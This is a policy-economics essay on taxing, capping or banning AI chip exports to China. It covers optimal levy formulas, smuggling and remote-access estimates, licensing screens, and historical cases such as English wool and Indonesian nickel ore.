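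Some governments restrict trade to make another country poorer. Sturm (2022), in *A Theory of Economic Sanctions as Terms-of-Trade Manipulation*, shows that the best taxes for this purpose are the classical ones, scaled up. The author, who now publishes as John Becko, gives the rule as

sanction tax = (1 − λ) × classical tax,

where λ is what the sanctioning country would pay to make the other country a dollar richer. It is negative if the country would give up money to do damage. Mild sanctions can make the sanctioning country richer, since some of the other country's losses become its own gains. Harsher ones cost it money, and it ends up banning exports one product at a time.

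With an elasticity of 2, a ban on chips becomes the best sanction once the United States is willing to lose a dollar for each dollar China loses, but that threshold falls to 30 cents with an elasticity of 1.3. These results assume competing sellers, no retaliation, and an aim of general economic damage. American chip controls have a narrower purpose. A government trying to make China poorer would tax anything Chinese buyers could not easily do without, whatever its military value.

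### When a rival can take the lost sales

The analysis so far has assumed that no foreign competitor responds to the exporting country's levy. In 1985 the economists James Brander and Barbara Spencer studied two firms from different countries competing for the same buyers. They found that a government could make its country richer by subsidising its exporter, because the subsidy leads the foreign firm to produce less.

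Suppose an American and a Chinese chipmaker sell identical chips in China. The price is 100 minus their total output, and each chip costs either firm 10 to make. Each firm chooses its most profitable output given what the other makes. Without a levy or subsidy, that output is half the difference between 90 and the other firm's output, so each makes 30 chips. A levy of 22.5 per chip raises the American firm's cost to 32.5. The American firm then cuts its output to 15 chips, and the Chinese firm raises its output to 37.5.

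| Policy | Price | American chips | Chinese chips | Buyers' total | American income | Chinese firm's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 22.5 | 32.5 | 45 | 22.5 | 67.5 | 1,012.5 | 506 |
| Free trade | 40 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 | 900 |
| Levy of 22.5 | 47.5 | 15 | 37.5 | 52.5 | 562.5 | 1,406 |
| Ban | 55 | 0 | 45 | 45 | 0 | 2,025 |

American income is the firm's profit plus any levy revenue, or minus the cost of any subsidy. If the chips did no harm, a subsidy would be the best policy, which is Brander and Spencer's result.

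The levy and the ban both reduce the number of chips that Chinese buyers get and increase the Chinese chipmaker's output. For every two chips that the American firm withholds, the Chinese firm makes one more. The levy cuts the buyers' total by 7.5 chips and adds 7.5 to the rival's output, while both figures are 15 for the ban. For each chip kept from buyers, the levy therefore builds up the rival just as much as the ban does, but it reduces American income by 45 rather than 60.

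If each chip in China does harm h, whoever made it, the best levy in this example is

t = (h − q)/2,

where q is the American firm's output under that levy. There are two differences from the single-seller rule, under which the levy equals the harm. The harm counts only half, because the rival replaces half of the missing chips. The government also has to allow for sales that its own firm loses to the rival. No levy is worthwhile unless h exceeds 30, three times what a chip costs to make. The levy of 22.5 is right when h is 60, and a ban only when h reaches 90.

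The result changes if firms choose prices rather than quantities. Eaton and Grossman, in *Optimal trade and industrial policy under oligopoly*, found that a subsidy is often best when firms choose quantities, while a tax is generally best when they choose prices. When a levy leads the American firm to raise its price, the Chinese firm can raise its own price without losing as many customers. The higher Chinese price helps the American firm, and the United States can gain overall.

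The gain from the best levy may be small. Suppose each firm's sales are 60 minus twice its own price plus the other firm's price, and each chip costs 10 to make. The best levy is then about 2.2 and raises American income by less than half a per cent. The Chinese firm still gains, because it sells slightly more chips at a slightly higher price.

Chipmakers have to reserve factory capacity, packaging and memory long before they sell a chip, so the quantity model probably fits them better. But that model assumes the Chinese firm can expand. If the firm can make only 30 chips, a ban cuts the buyers' total from 60 to 30 rather than to 45, and the levy of 22.5 cuts it to 48.75. The Chinese firm still earns more from each chip, and its profit doubles under the ban. As long as it cannot expand, however, the best levy again equals the full harm, because nobody replaces the withheld chips.

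### Buyers who can build their own

Arms exporters face a similar problem. Levine and Smith (1995), in *The arms trade and arms control*, modelled a few suppliers that care about both profit and security, and many buyers that worry about their neighbours. They used it to assess a supplier cartel that would tax arms exports and pass the money to the buyers. Such a refund makes some sense for weapons, because countries buy them largely to keep up with each other. The countries in a region could all buy fewer without becoming less safe, and the refund would give them a reason to agree to this. A refund seems less suitable for AI chips, which have great civilian value to a country even if its neighbours have none.

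Free trade in arms can harm the security of other countries, and *The Arms Trade Game* (Levine and Smith, 2000) notes that suppliers gain from coordinating their controls. The main American suppliers of AI chips are already under one government's rules, but Huawei, their most important competitor in China, has no reason to join a cartel meant to limit Chinese computing power.

Controls can also encourage buyers to become producers. Levine, Mouzakis and Smith (2000), in *Arms export controls and emerging domestic producers*, explain that an embargo raises the effective price of imports and so makes domestic production more attractive. For example, *Arms export controls and the proliferation of military technology* (2010) recounts that Australia developed its own electronic protection for fighter aircraft after the United States denied it the technology. A levy also makes domestic production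 more attractive, but to a smaller degree.

Levine and Smith (2000), in *Arms Export Controls and Proliferation*, treat the decision to build an arms industry as an irreversible investment under uncertainty. A country that has paid for factories will keep using them even if imports become available again. A two-year ban could therefore affect the buyer's production for much longer than two years. But a buyer that expects the ban to end soon may not build at all.

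### Whether sales keep China dependent on American chips

Supporters of exports say that selling chips to China keeps its companies reliant on American technology. ITIF's *Export Controls Should Advance US Semiconductor Leadership* argues that because chip design has high fixed costs, sales in China help American firms pay for research while depriving Chinese firms of the customers they need to grow. ITIF accepts that these sales can only delay China's independence from American technology. It opposes taking a share of the revenue and would instead make Chinese buyers wait six or twelve months for each new chip.

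Others think that China will replace American chips whatever the United States does. William Reinsch, a trade specialist, argues in CSIS's *Smart Decision or Big Shakedown?* that neither withholding chips nor selling them freely will change China's plans. Two fellows at the Center for European Policy Analysis disagreed about what this meant for the 15 per cent deal of 2025. Christopher Cytera expected China to develop its own chips anyway and thought the United States might as well collect some money in the meantime. Elly Rostoum thought that letting companies pay for licences defeated the purpose of the controls.

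The two claims can both be true over different periods. In 2026 Chinese chipmakers were far from replacing American supply. Based on CNAS's estimate of their output, they would have needed to increase it about sixfold to replace the two million H200s that Chinese companies had ordered. The jump in black-market prices for old A100 servers also suggests that buyers could not get enough good Chinese chips.

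The main constraint on Huawei was a shortage of high-bandwidth memory, not a lack of customers. This weakens the argument that selling US chips to China would hold Huawei back. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, an imported H200 doesn't take a sale from Huawei and adds to China's computing power. In Costinot and Werning's formula, the ratio Δe/Δx is then close to 1. If the memory shortage eases, as Epoch AI expects, imports would begin to displace Chinese chips, and the case for selling would strengthen.

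But Beijing can keep American chips from displacing Huawei's by using import permits and pressing companies to buy American chips only when necessary. If officials admit only enough foreign chips to cover what Chinese factories cannot supply, Huawei will not lose any customers to those imports.

Beijing's behaviour does support one part of ITIF's argument. Chinese officials would have had less reason to discourage purchases of American chips if they thought the chips posed no threat to domestic producers. Costinot and Werning explain how discouraging imports can make sense for a country whose producers learn from experience and share some of what they learn. Such a country should tax imports that reduce the industry's output, such as competing chips, and subsidise those that increase it, such as manufacturing equipment. However, the restrictions do not prove that Beijing was protecting Huawei,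 because security worries about American chips could also explain them.

The best-known evidence on learning in chipmaking comes from memory chips, where Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1994 that a producer's costs fell by about 20 per cent each time its cumulative output doubled. To see what this could mean for a ban, suppose that in the two-seller example the Chinese firm's cost starts at 40 per chip and the American firm's is still 10. Under free trade the Chinese firm makes 10 chips and buyers get 50 in total. Under a ban the Chinese firm triples its output to 30, but buyers get only those 30 chips.

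If the Chinese firm had made 10 chips before a one-year ban, it would have made 40 by the end of the ban, compared with 20 under free trade. At Irwin and Klenow's rate, its cost would fall to 25.6 instead of 32. When American sales resumed, Chinese buyers would get a total of 54.8 chips that year instead of 52.7. That gain of about two chips is far smaller than the 20 they lost during the ban. If they gained that much every year, they would need more than nine years to make up the loss.

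The American firm's profit in the year after the ban is 11 per cent lower than it would have been without one. In this example, learning by doing therefore gives more support to the commercial case for selling chips than to the security case. Irwin and Klenow also found that experience with one generation of memory chips usually helped little with the next, which would make the rival's advantage fade sooner. But the calculation leaves out new factories and research. A protected market might do much more to encourage these than to lower the cost of existing production.

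Software may also keep buyers on American chips. Engineers who have written programs for Nvidia's chips must spend time and money adapting them to Huawei's. Matthew Eitel, a colleague of Cytera and Rostoum, wrote in 2025 that problems with Huawei chips had delayed a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. New sales would help preserve this reliance on Nvidia's software, but it has also lasted through three years of export controls. China already has a large stock of Nvidia chips, and its engineers can keep using Nvidia's software on them.

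A levy fits poorly with a strategy of keeping China dependent on American chips because it makes them more expensive relative to Huawei's. The levy would have cost Nvidia little at the volumes sold in 2026. Even in the quarter to October, the charge was at most about half a per cent of Nvidia's revenue, so its research did not depend on that money. If sales approached the $100 billion a year that Jensen Huang has claimed for the Chinese market, ITIF's concern about research spending would be more justified.

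Chinese companies deciding whether to invest in domestic chips also have to consider how long American supply will last. The United States stopped and restarted H20 sales within a few months in 2025, so a buyer may invest in domestic chips even when the levy is low, in case of another ban. A levy would give China less reason than a ban to build its own chip industry only if Chinese companies expected the United States to keep selling.

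## Smuggling, remote access and dangerous buyers

Some chips reach China outside the channel where officials collect the levy, and some buyers would do more harm with them than others. The levy rates in the previous section do not reflect either problem. Smugglers probably brought more chips into China in 2025 than Nvidia sold there under the 25 per cent tariff in 2026. Chinese companies also rent computing power from data centres in other countries, which a levy on exports to China does not cover. A levy can take business away from smugglers, but mainly by letting in legally the chips they would have carried, and it does not stop a dangerous buyer who is willing to pay.

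### When smuggling pays

A smuggler's gain is the gap between the price of a chip in China and its price elsewhere, minus the cost of evading the controls and the expected penalty. Becker, Murphy and Grossman (2006), in *The Market for Illegal Goods*, worked this out for illegal drugs. Let c be the price of a chip outside China, A the cost of evasion, p the chance that the authorities catch the shipment and seize the chip, and F the penalty if they do. To break even, a smuggler must sell each chip that gets through for

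(c + A + pF)/(1 − p).

The formula divides by 1 − p because revenue from the chips that arrive has to cover the cost of those that don't. The table uses the reported H200 price of $27,000 for c, with an invented evasion cost of $3,000 and an invented penalty of $10,000 per chip.

| Chance of seizure | Price the smuggler needs | Gap over the price elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $32,100 | $5,100 |
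| 10% | $34,400 | $7,400 |
| 20% | $40,000 | $13,000 |
| 40% | $56,700 | $29,700 |

If smugglers compete and can supply any number of chips, the Chinese price settles at the figure in the middle column. A ban then reduces imports as much as a levy equal to the price gap would, but the government doesn't receive the money. With a 10 per cent chance of seizure, $3,000 of the $7,400 gap goes on evasion, about $3,300 on replacing seized chips and about $1,100 on penalties.

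The gap also limits how high a levy can go, because buyers will pay it only if a smuggled chip would cost them more. A 25 per cent levy adds $6,750 to the price of a $27,000 chip, bringing it to $33,750. In the example, smugglers could undercut that price only if their chance of losing a shipment were well below 10 per cent. If anyone in China can legally buy an H200 for $33,750, nobody will pay a smuggler more.

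That limit applies only to chip models that buyers can get freely. When Chinese customs held up H200s, resellers' premiums reached about twice the levy. Blackwell chips cannot legally enter China, so the limit does not apply to them, although a company that can buy enough H200s may want fewer smuggled Blackwells.

A little evidence suggests that legal sales reduce smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that smugglers moved more than $1 billion of AI chips into China between April and July 2025, while the United States was blocking sales of the H20. Demand for smuggled chips appeared to fall when Washington lifted the restriction. It is unclear whether demand recovered after H20 sales did not resume.

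### Whether a levy or a ban is easier to enforce

Becker and colleagues argue that a tax can reduce consumption more than prohibition does. Suppose the government keeps up its enforcement against smugglers, so that a smuggled chip still costs $34,400, but also allows legal sales with a levy of slightly under $7,400. Legal chips are then a little cheaper than smuggled ones, so buyers switch to them. Imports are almost the same as under the ban, but the government collects the levy and has few smugglers left to prosecute. Because it will seldom have to carry out penalties, it can threaten heavier ones and raise the levy further.

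The argument assumes the government can make the penalties as severe as necessary. American authorities can prosecute people who divert chips from the United States or, with help from other governments, from third countries. They have little power over sellers in China, where trading in these chips is legal, as Epoch AI notes. The argument also assumes legal sellers can meet all the demand at the taxed price. But H200 buyers needed permission from two governments and at times could not get it.

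For the newest chips, the size of the levy is a bigger problem. In April 2026 Chinese buyers were paying roughly $56,000 more per B300 than the American list price. If the United States had legalised those sales with a 25 per cent levy, smuggling would probably have collapsed, but Chinese buyers would have bought many more B300s. To keep the number about the same, the levy would have had to be close to $56,000 per chip, or 45 per cent of what buyers were paying. A fall in smuggling is therefore a poor measure of a levy's success if the aim is to limit the total number of chips.

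Becker and colleagues' case against prohibition also depends on how buyers respond to price. When demand is inelastic, as they believe it is for drugs, tougher enforcement raises the price proportionally more than it cuts sales, so smugglers' revenue rises. Demand for chips seems to be slightly elastic. With the elasticity of 1.3 inferred earlier from Nvidia's profit margin, raising the chance of seizure from 10 to 20 per cent would cut smuggled sales by about 18 per cent and smugglers' revenue by about 4 per cent. Becker and colleagues accept that if enforcement were free, the best policy would be to eliminate any good that has elastic demand and does more harm than it is worth to its users. An American government that gives no weight to Chinese buyers' gains is more likely to conclude that chips do more harm than they are worth.

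Glaeser and Shleifer (2001), in *A Reason for Quantity Regulation*, argue the opposite, that violations of a simple quantity rule can be easier to detect than unpaid taxes. One of their examples is a ban on Sunday liquor sales. Anyone walking past an open shop can see that its owner is breaking the law, whereas an inspector enforcing a tax on Sunday sales would have to check the accounts.

In their model, an enforcer weighs the gain from a conviction against the cost of getting one. Suppose the gain is worth 10, proving a violation costs 6, and finding an unpaid tax costs another 8. The enforcer will pursue breaches of a ban, which cost 6 to prosecute, but will ignore tax evasion, which costs 14. Only the ban then has any effect, even though the tax would be the better policy if someone enforced it. Becker and colleagues reply that punishing illegal suppliers also takes considerable public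 money, and that counting it often reverses the conclusion.

Both arguments apply in part to chips. Nvidia and AMD are the main American sellers and need a licence for each sale, so officials can easily check whether they have paid the levy. Finding chips that never entered the legal channel is harder. A complete ban on a chip model makes this easier, because almost any recently made example in China is evidence of a violation. C4ADS (2026), a research group that investigates illicit networks, searched Chinese government records and found that universities and research institutions had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. If those models had been on legal sale, investigators would have had to check the purchases against export licences to show a violation.

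Any cap above zero has the same drawback as a levy, since a legal H200 looks the same as a smuggled one. Glaeser and Shleifer's argument therefore supports bans but gives little reason to prefer a cap to a levy.

### How many chips smugglers move

The first widely cited estimate, from CNAS (2025), was that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. Those chips would have provided about 10 per cent of the training capacity China acquired that year, within a range of 1 to 40 per cent. CNAS extrapolated from known cases using a model of how smuggling works, rather than counting confirmed shipments.

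Epoch AI extended the estimate to the end of 2025, using two methods:

1. It added up the chips in public allegations of diversion, which came to the equivalent of about 282,000 H100s. It then allowed for false or exaggerated claims, and assumed that the authorities and journalists had detected about a quarter of all diversion. The result was 530,000, with a 90 per cent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.
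2. It multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each one handles. For 2024 it assumed between 38 and 150 sellers, with most handling between about 200 and 12,000 chips a year. After adding chips that bypass these sellers, it got 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

Epoch AI's combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, the figure used earlier to estimate China's total computing power. Measured in H100-equivalents, smuggling roughly tripled between 2024 and 2025 because more chips were smuggled and more of them were Blackwells.

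| Estimate | Central figure | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| CNAS, chips in 2024 | 140,000 | about 20,000 to 800,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips in 2024 | 169,000 | 66,000 to 440,000 |
| Epoch AI, chips in 2025 | 280,000 | 110,000 to 751,000 |
| Epoch AI, H100-equivalents, 2024 and 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

The agreement between these estimates is weaker evidence than it looks, because Epoch AI borrowed much of its second method from CNAS. In its first method, two cases account for about 90 per cent of the alleged total. One is Megaspeed. In the other, American prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware. Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators catch perhaps a quarter to a third of cases. It considers anything from 10 to 80 per cent plausible for chips, and the result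 varies eightfold across that range.

Trade statistics provide a more independent check. In September 2026 Epoch AI found that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. At about $31,000 per chip, the price implied by the Supermicro case, the difference would be about 100,000 chips, or a fifth of Epoch AI's total. Countries' trade records often disagree for innocent reasons, so smuggling may not explain all of the difference. Individual shipments are much harder to find. C4ADS traced 50 that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025, worth a total of about $13.4 million.

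None of these estimates covers 2026. Higher black-market prices made smuggling more profitable that year, but the authorities also broke up several large operations. Even the low end of Epoch AI's range for 2025 matches the roughly 110,000 H200s that Nvidia could have sold to China by late October 2026, so the taxed channel was probably smaller than the smuggling channel.

### Megaspeed and the limits of tracking

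Megaspeed, a Singapore company founded in 2023, filled data centres in Southeast Asia with Nvidia chips and rented the computing power to Chinese technology companies. C4ADS cites reports that Megaspeed was the region's largest importer of Nvidia hardware, with $4.6 billion in imports, and found a network of owners who may have ties to China. The rentals were generally legal, but American investigators suspect that the company also sent chips to China, which would have been illegal.

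The suspicion comes partly from press reports, quoted by Epoch AI, that Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but that Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI assumes that most of the 50,000 unaccounted for were Blackwells, but its model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

Singapore has investigated whether someone made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia and may then have gone elsewhere. Malaysia opened its own inquiry, and the US Justice Department is leading a criminal investigation, according to *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026).

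Accounts differ on when Nvidia blocked sales to Megaspeed. The Commerce and Justice departments said that Commerce began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025, and that Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list the next month. Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, told House investigators that he called for the block in October 2025, after Nvidia could not satisfactorily inspect a Malaysian site. AsiaOne reports that Teter also said Nvidia did not tell the US government about the block, or automatically warn all the manufacturers that build servers with its chips. A manufacturer that had not heard about the block could have kept selling to Megaspeed.

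Teter testified that Nvidia does not know where all its export-controlled chips are. The chips have no built-in tracking and reach customers through several channels. Nvidia usually knows which companies buy from server makers such as Dell, but has much more trouble identifying the customers of cloud providers. Nvidia had enrolled more than 100,000 processors in a new tracking system called Fleet Intelligence, which is fewer than Megaspeed alone had imported.

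Neither a levy nor a cap on exports to China would have covered Megaspeed's purchases, because their declared destination was Southeast Asia. If the missing chips were mostly Blackwells, their buyers could get only an older substitute through the legal H200 channel.

### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can rent time on one in another country. The chip never enters China, so a ban, cap or levy on exports to China does not affect the rental. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that Chinese companies had access to the equivalent of about 2.8 million H100s, with a 90 per cent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. Most of that came from domestic supply and chips rented abroad.

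Renting chips abroad limits what a levy can achieve. Suppose renting a chip in Malaysia costs a Chinese developer $4,000 more over the chip's life than owning the same chip at home. A levy of $3,000 would not change the developer's choice, but a levy of $6,750 would make renting cheaper. The developer would then use as much computing power as before, and the government would collect nothing.

Some governments might still welcome that switch. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, point out that cloud companies already measure their customers' usage for billing and could cut off access at any time. They could do so if relations with China worsened or a customer turned out to be dangerous, whereas a chip already exported there cannot be taken back. A rented chip may therefore do less harm than an exported one, provided the cloud company knows its customers and is willing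 to refuse some of them.

Since November 2023, American rules have required a company headquartered in China to have a licence to receive advanced chips, even at a site in another country, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. BIS repeated this in guidance on 31 May 2026. But a Chinese company could still rent chips from a foreign owner such as Megaspeed. The House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to cloud services, but the Senate had not passed it when BIS acted in November.

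The Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the exporter knows that the site will supply a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Data centres that already do this have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those that online shops and social media companies use.

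BIS also began requiring licences for all advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American companies are exempt if the required reports are filed.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million points of total processing performance, or roughly 760 H100s. The count combines data centres that work together as one system and includes chips that an operator switches to Chinese customers after export.

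Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a threshold of 760 is low enough to catch it. But the threshold does little to stop a small group from misusing an existing model, which needs only a few dozen chips to run. Tang and Tran, who wrote before the rule, warned that customers can stay under such thresholds by dividing up their work. A lower threshold would make that harder, but would also subject more researchers and ordinary businesses to monitoring.

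The restriction depends on exporters and data centres knowing who their customers are and who owns those customers. Teter said this information was the hardest for Nvidia to get. Disagreement within the government may also weaken enforcement. BIS announced that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed its release. According to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*, Chris McGuire, a former State Department official, took this as a sign that the Commerce Department, which also decides on the licences, had resisted the rule.

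The rule restricts renting but does not tax it. A Chinese company whose cloud provider gets a licence can use Blackwell chips abroad without paying a levy, while one that imports an older H200 bears some or all of the 25 per cent tariff. Tang and Tran also expected tighter limits on renting to push some customers towards buying or smuggling chips. B300s were offered for sale in China within days of the new rule, which fits their prediction but could have other causes.

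### Why a price does not sort buyers by danger

Suppose that two buyers in China each want one chip. A hospital company values it at $30,000 more than it costs to supply, and its use does $5,000 of harm. A weapons laboratory values it at $60,000 more than the cost, and does $80,000 of harm. (These figures are invented.)

| Policy | Who gets a chip | Buyers' gains minus harm |
|---|---|---|
| Levy below $30,000 | both | $5,000 |
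| Levy between $30,000 and $60,000 | the laboratory only | −$20,000 |
| Levy above $60,000, or a ban | neither | none |
| Licence for the hospital company only | the hospital company | $25,000 |

No single levy lets the hospital company buy chips and keeps the laboratory from buying them. Raising the levy from $20,000 to $40,000 makes things worse, because it drives away only the harmless buyer. A cap of one chip has the same effect if the buyers can bid for that chip.

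If the government counts only its own revenue and the harm, a ban is better than any levy. A levy just under $30,000 raises almost $60,000 from the two buyers, but they cause $85,000 of harm. A levy just under $60,000 raises almost that much from the laboratory alone, which causes $80,000 of harm. The government gains only if it sells to the hospital company and refuses the laboratory.

If the laboratory instead valued the chip at only $20,000, a levy of $25,000 would stop it from buying, but not the hospital company. It isn't clear which case is more realistic. Armed forces may care little about price, but a large internet company with millions of paying users might outbid a public laboratory with a fixed budget. Most of the institutions that C4ADS found buying restricted chips had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, so such buyers do get chips despite a ban. But C4ADS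 searched government records, which would not show purchases by private companies.

Economists have a rule for the best single charge when users do different amounts of harm. Diamond (1973), in *Consumption Externalities and Imperfect Corrective Pricing*, showed that it should equal a weighted average of the harms, where each user's weight is how strongly that user responds to price. With two groups of chip buyers, the best levy is

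t = (h₁r₁ + h₂r₂)/(r₁ + r₂),

where h is the harm per chip in each group and r is the number of chips that the group gives up when the price rises by a small amount. The reason is that a buyer who is just put off by the levy valued the chip at t more than it cost to supply. Raising the levy slightly therefore costs buyers t for each chip they give up and prevents h of harm, and at the best rate the totals are equal. This assumes competing sellers and a government that counts buyers' gains.

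Suppose that commercial buyers take 80 per cent of the chips and do $5,000 of harm with each, while weapons laboratories take 20 per cent and do $80,000 of harm with each. The average harm is $20,000 per chip. But if a price rise of $1,000 makes commercial buyers give up 9,000 chips and the laboratories only 1,000, the best levy is

(9 × 5,000 + 1 × 80,000)/10 = $12,500.

Dangerous buyers justify a high levy only to the extent that it deters them. If the laboratories did not respond to price at all, the best levy would fall to $5,000, even though they would still do most of the damage, because a higher levy would deter only harmless buyers.

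The right levy can be lower still when users affect one another. *Consumption externalities and Imperfect Competitive Pricing* (Struyven, 2012), a set of teaching notes on Diamond's paper, explains that it can even be zero or negative. Something similar could happen with chips during a shortage if a levy drove away commercial buyers and left more chips for the laboratories.

Charging each group a levy equal to the harm it does would solve the problem in theory, but officials who can recognise a weapons laboratory can refuse it a licence instead. Different rates would also encourage resale, because a commercial buyer who had paid a $5,000 levy could sell the chip to a laboratory facing an $80,000 levy.

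### How well licensing sorts buyers

Licensing lets officials judge each buyer individually, which a uniform levy cannot do. Besides the end-user conditions described earlier, the January 2026 rule on H200s (Federal Register, 2026) requires Chinese buyers to prevent unauthorised remote access and requires licence applicants to list any remote users from China and seven other places.

The results suggest that this sorting of buyers is far from reliable. The Pentagon has linked Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD to the Chinese military, yet they account for 31 per cent of the H200s and MI325Xs that BIS had approved by May 2026.

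The approvals do not prove that BIS made a mistake. An approval does not necessarily mean a completed sale, as Huamani and Rugaber note, and being on the Pentagon's list does not automatically bar a company from receiving American exports. BIS said its conditions were significantly stricter than before, and it approved only about a quarter of the chips requested. But those totals do not show whether it rejected the more dangerous buyers or just approved fewer chips.

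The four companies also show why dividing buyers into harmless and dangerous is too simple. Most of their business is civilian, but the same data centre could serve shoppers and a military contractor on the same day. Tang and Tran describe the checks as structurally very difficult, because owners can move chips after import, shell companies can hide who benefits, and China deliberately mixes civilian and military work.

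Even poor screening can do better than a single levy. In the two-buyer example, suppose officials approve 80 per cent of hospital companies and mistakenly approve half of the laboratories. The average net benefit per pair of applicants is 0.8 × $25,000 − 0.5 × $20,000 = $10,000, twice what the best levy achieves. But screening loses its value if chips are later passed on to laboratories. If officials approved every hospital company and no laboratories, but 44 per cent of the chips still ended up in laboratories, the result would be no better than selling to everyone at a low levy.

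Checks after the sale therefore matter as much as the licence. Tang and Tran report that Nvidia has software that can indicate which country a chip is in. They expect it to help decide which cases to investigate first, but not to stop diversion. In *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress proposed rules that depend on the chip's security features as well as the buyer. Companies in less trusted countries could import 200 H100-equivalents a year without a licence, or up to 1,700 if the chips had certified security features. The proposal excludes China and Russia because a determined state might defeat the features.

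Location checks inside China would have to work on the chips that the United States allows there, but Nvidia's location software appears to work only on Blackwell chips, which the company cannot sell to China. Teter told the House committees that Fleet Intelligence was not well suited to Hopper chips such as the H200.

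## What past export taxes and export bans achieved

Export taxes have usually raised money and reduced exports without stopping them. Bans have cut legal exports much further but raised no money, and smugglers have evaded both. Foreign rivals grew fastest where buyers could get the product elsewhere or copy it. The evidence comes from five cases and two cross-country studies. Of the five cases, only Britain's ban on exporting machinery aimed, like chip controls, to keep a technology from other countries. The other governments mostly wanted revenue, cheap food or local industry.

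Governments tax exports far more often than they ban them. Of the 371 restrictions on mineral and metal exports in OECD data for 2012, 144 were taxes, 20 were quotas and only three were complete bans (Terauds, 2017, *Using trade policy to drive value addition*). Bans have since become more common. They made up more than a fifth of new restrictions on raw materials in 2020 and 2021 (Guberman, Schreiber and Perry, 2024, *Export Restrictions on Minerals and Metals*).

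### English wool

Wool was medieval England's main export, and the Crown taxed it to pay for wars. An old local history, *Smuggling & Smugglers in Sussex*, gives the early duty as 20 shillings a bag. The Crown doubled it to 40 shillings in 1296, cut it to about 7 shillings, and later raised it again. Wool cost sixpence a pound at the time, so if a bag was a standard sack of 364 pounds, the duty ranged from about 4 to 22 per cent of the price.

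Extra duties from 1336 raised the total duty on English wool exports above 30 per cent, and merchants on the east coast began smuggling wool to the Low Countries. The Economic History Society's *Wool smuggling from England's eastern seaboard, c.1337–1345* describes court cases in which more than 650 people were accused, but the amount of wool smuggled is unknown.

Legal exports of English wool continued for centuries under the tax, but they shrank from more than 30,000 sacks a year in the mid-fourteenth century to fewer than 10,000 a century later. Exports of woollen cloth, which the Crown taxed much more lightly, grew over the same period, and foreign weavers bought more Spanish wool. War and plague also disrupted the trade, so the tax explains only part of the decline.

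Limits on where merchants could sell affected the price more quickly. From 1363, merchants could export wool only through Calais, which England then held. According to world4.eu, a popular history site, growers had three to five years' worth of unsold wool by 1390, and cloth-makers used the glut to push down the price. In 1391 the Crown let merchants export more freely again if they paid the duty.

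Parliament banned wool exports in 1660 to reserve the wool for English cloth-makers, and made smuggling it a felony in 1662. The harsher penalty did nothing to discourage smugglers on the south coast, according to *Smuggling & Smugglers in Sussex*. The ban lasted until 1824. Harper, a popular historian of smuggling, writes that such restrictions let cloth-makers dictate prices to the growers. Much of the gap between English and foreign prices, which had gone to the Crown under the tax, went to cloth-makers and smugglers under the ban.

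### Indonesian nickel ore

Indonesia has both taxed and banned exports of nickel ore, which allows a more direct comparison. Its government wanted companies to process the ore domestically instead of exporting it raw. It introduced a 20 per cent export duty in May 2012, yet exports reached 65 million tonnes in 2013, 90 per cent of which went to China. Part of that was stockpiling ahead of a ban the government had already announced.

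Indonesia banned nickel ore exports in January 2014 and exported none in 2015 or 2016. In January 2017 the government let companies export low-grade ore if they committed to building smelters. According to the consultancy CRU, it taxed these exports at up to 10 per cent, depending on how far construction had progressed. Exports resumed, then stopped again when the government restored the full ban in January 2020.

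Some nickel ore still left Indonesia after the second ban. The country's anti-corruption commission said in 2023 that Chinese customs had recorded about 5 million tonnes arriving in the two and a half years after the ban. That is roughly 2 million tonnes a year, or 3 per cent of the 2013 level, and some of it may have been iron ore that contained nickel.

Terauds estimated that Indonesia initially lost $4.5 billion in export earnings, $270 million in government revenue and 30,000 mining jobs because of the ban. The export earnings figure is probably too high because it uses the price of ore delivered to Shanghai, which includes shipping.

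The processing industry then grew quickly. Indonesia had two nickel smelters before 2014 and at least 29 nickel refineries in 2021. Guberman and colleagues found that the country's exports of nickel products rose from less than $1 billion in 2015 to nearly $20 billion in 2022. The government had also hoped to slow mining, but mine output almost doubled between 2013 and 2022.

Much of the new industry belongs to Chinese companies, which invested in Indonesia because they could no longer buy the ore. The research institute IISD (2026) calls this a dual dependence, in which Indonesia has the ore while Chinese firms control the processing and the route to market. In *Nickel, Steel and Cars*, Kee and Xie (2025) studied the Indonesian industries that use steel, a major product of nickel. The domestic share of these industries' export value rose by 5.6 per cent relative to other industries between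 2011 and 2020. But cheaper local steel also drew in smaller, less efficient firms, and manufacturers still relied heavily on imported steel.

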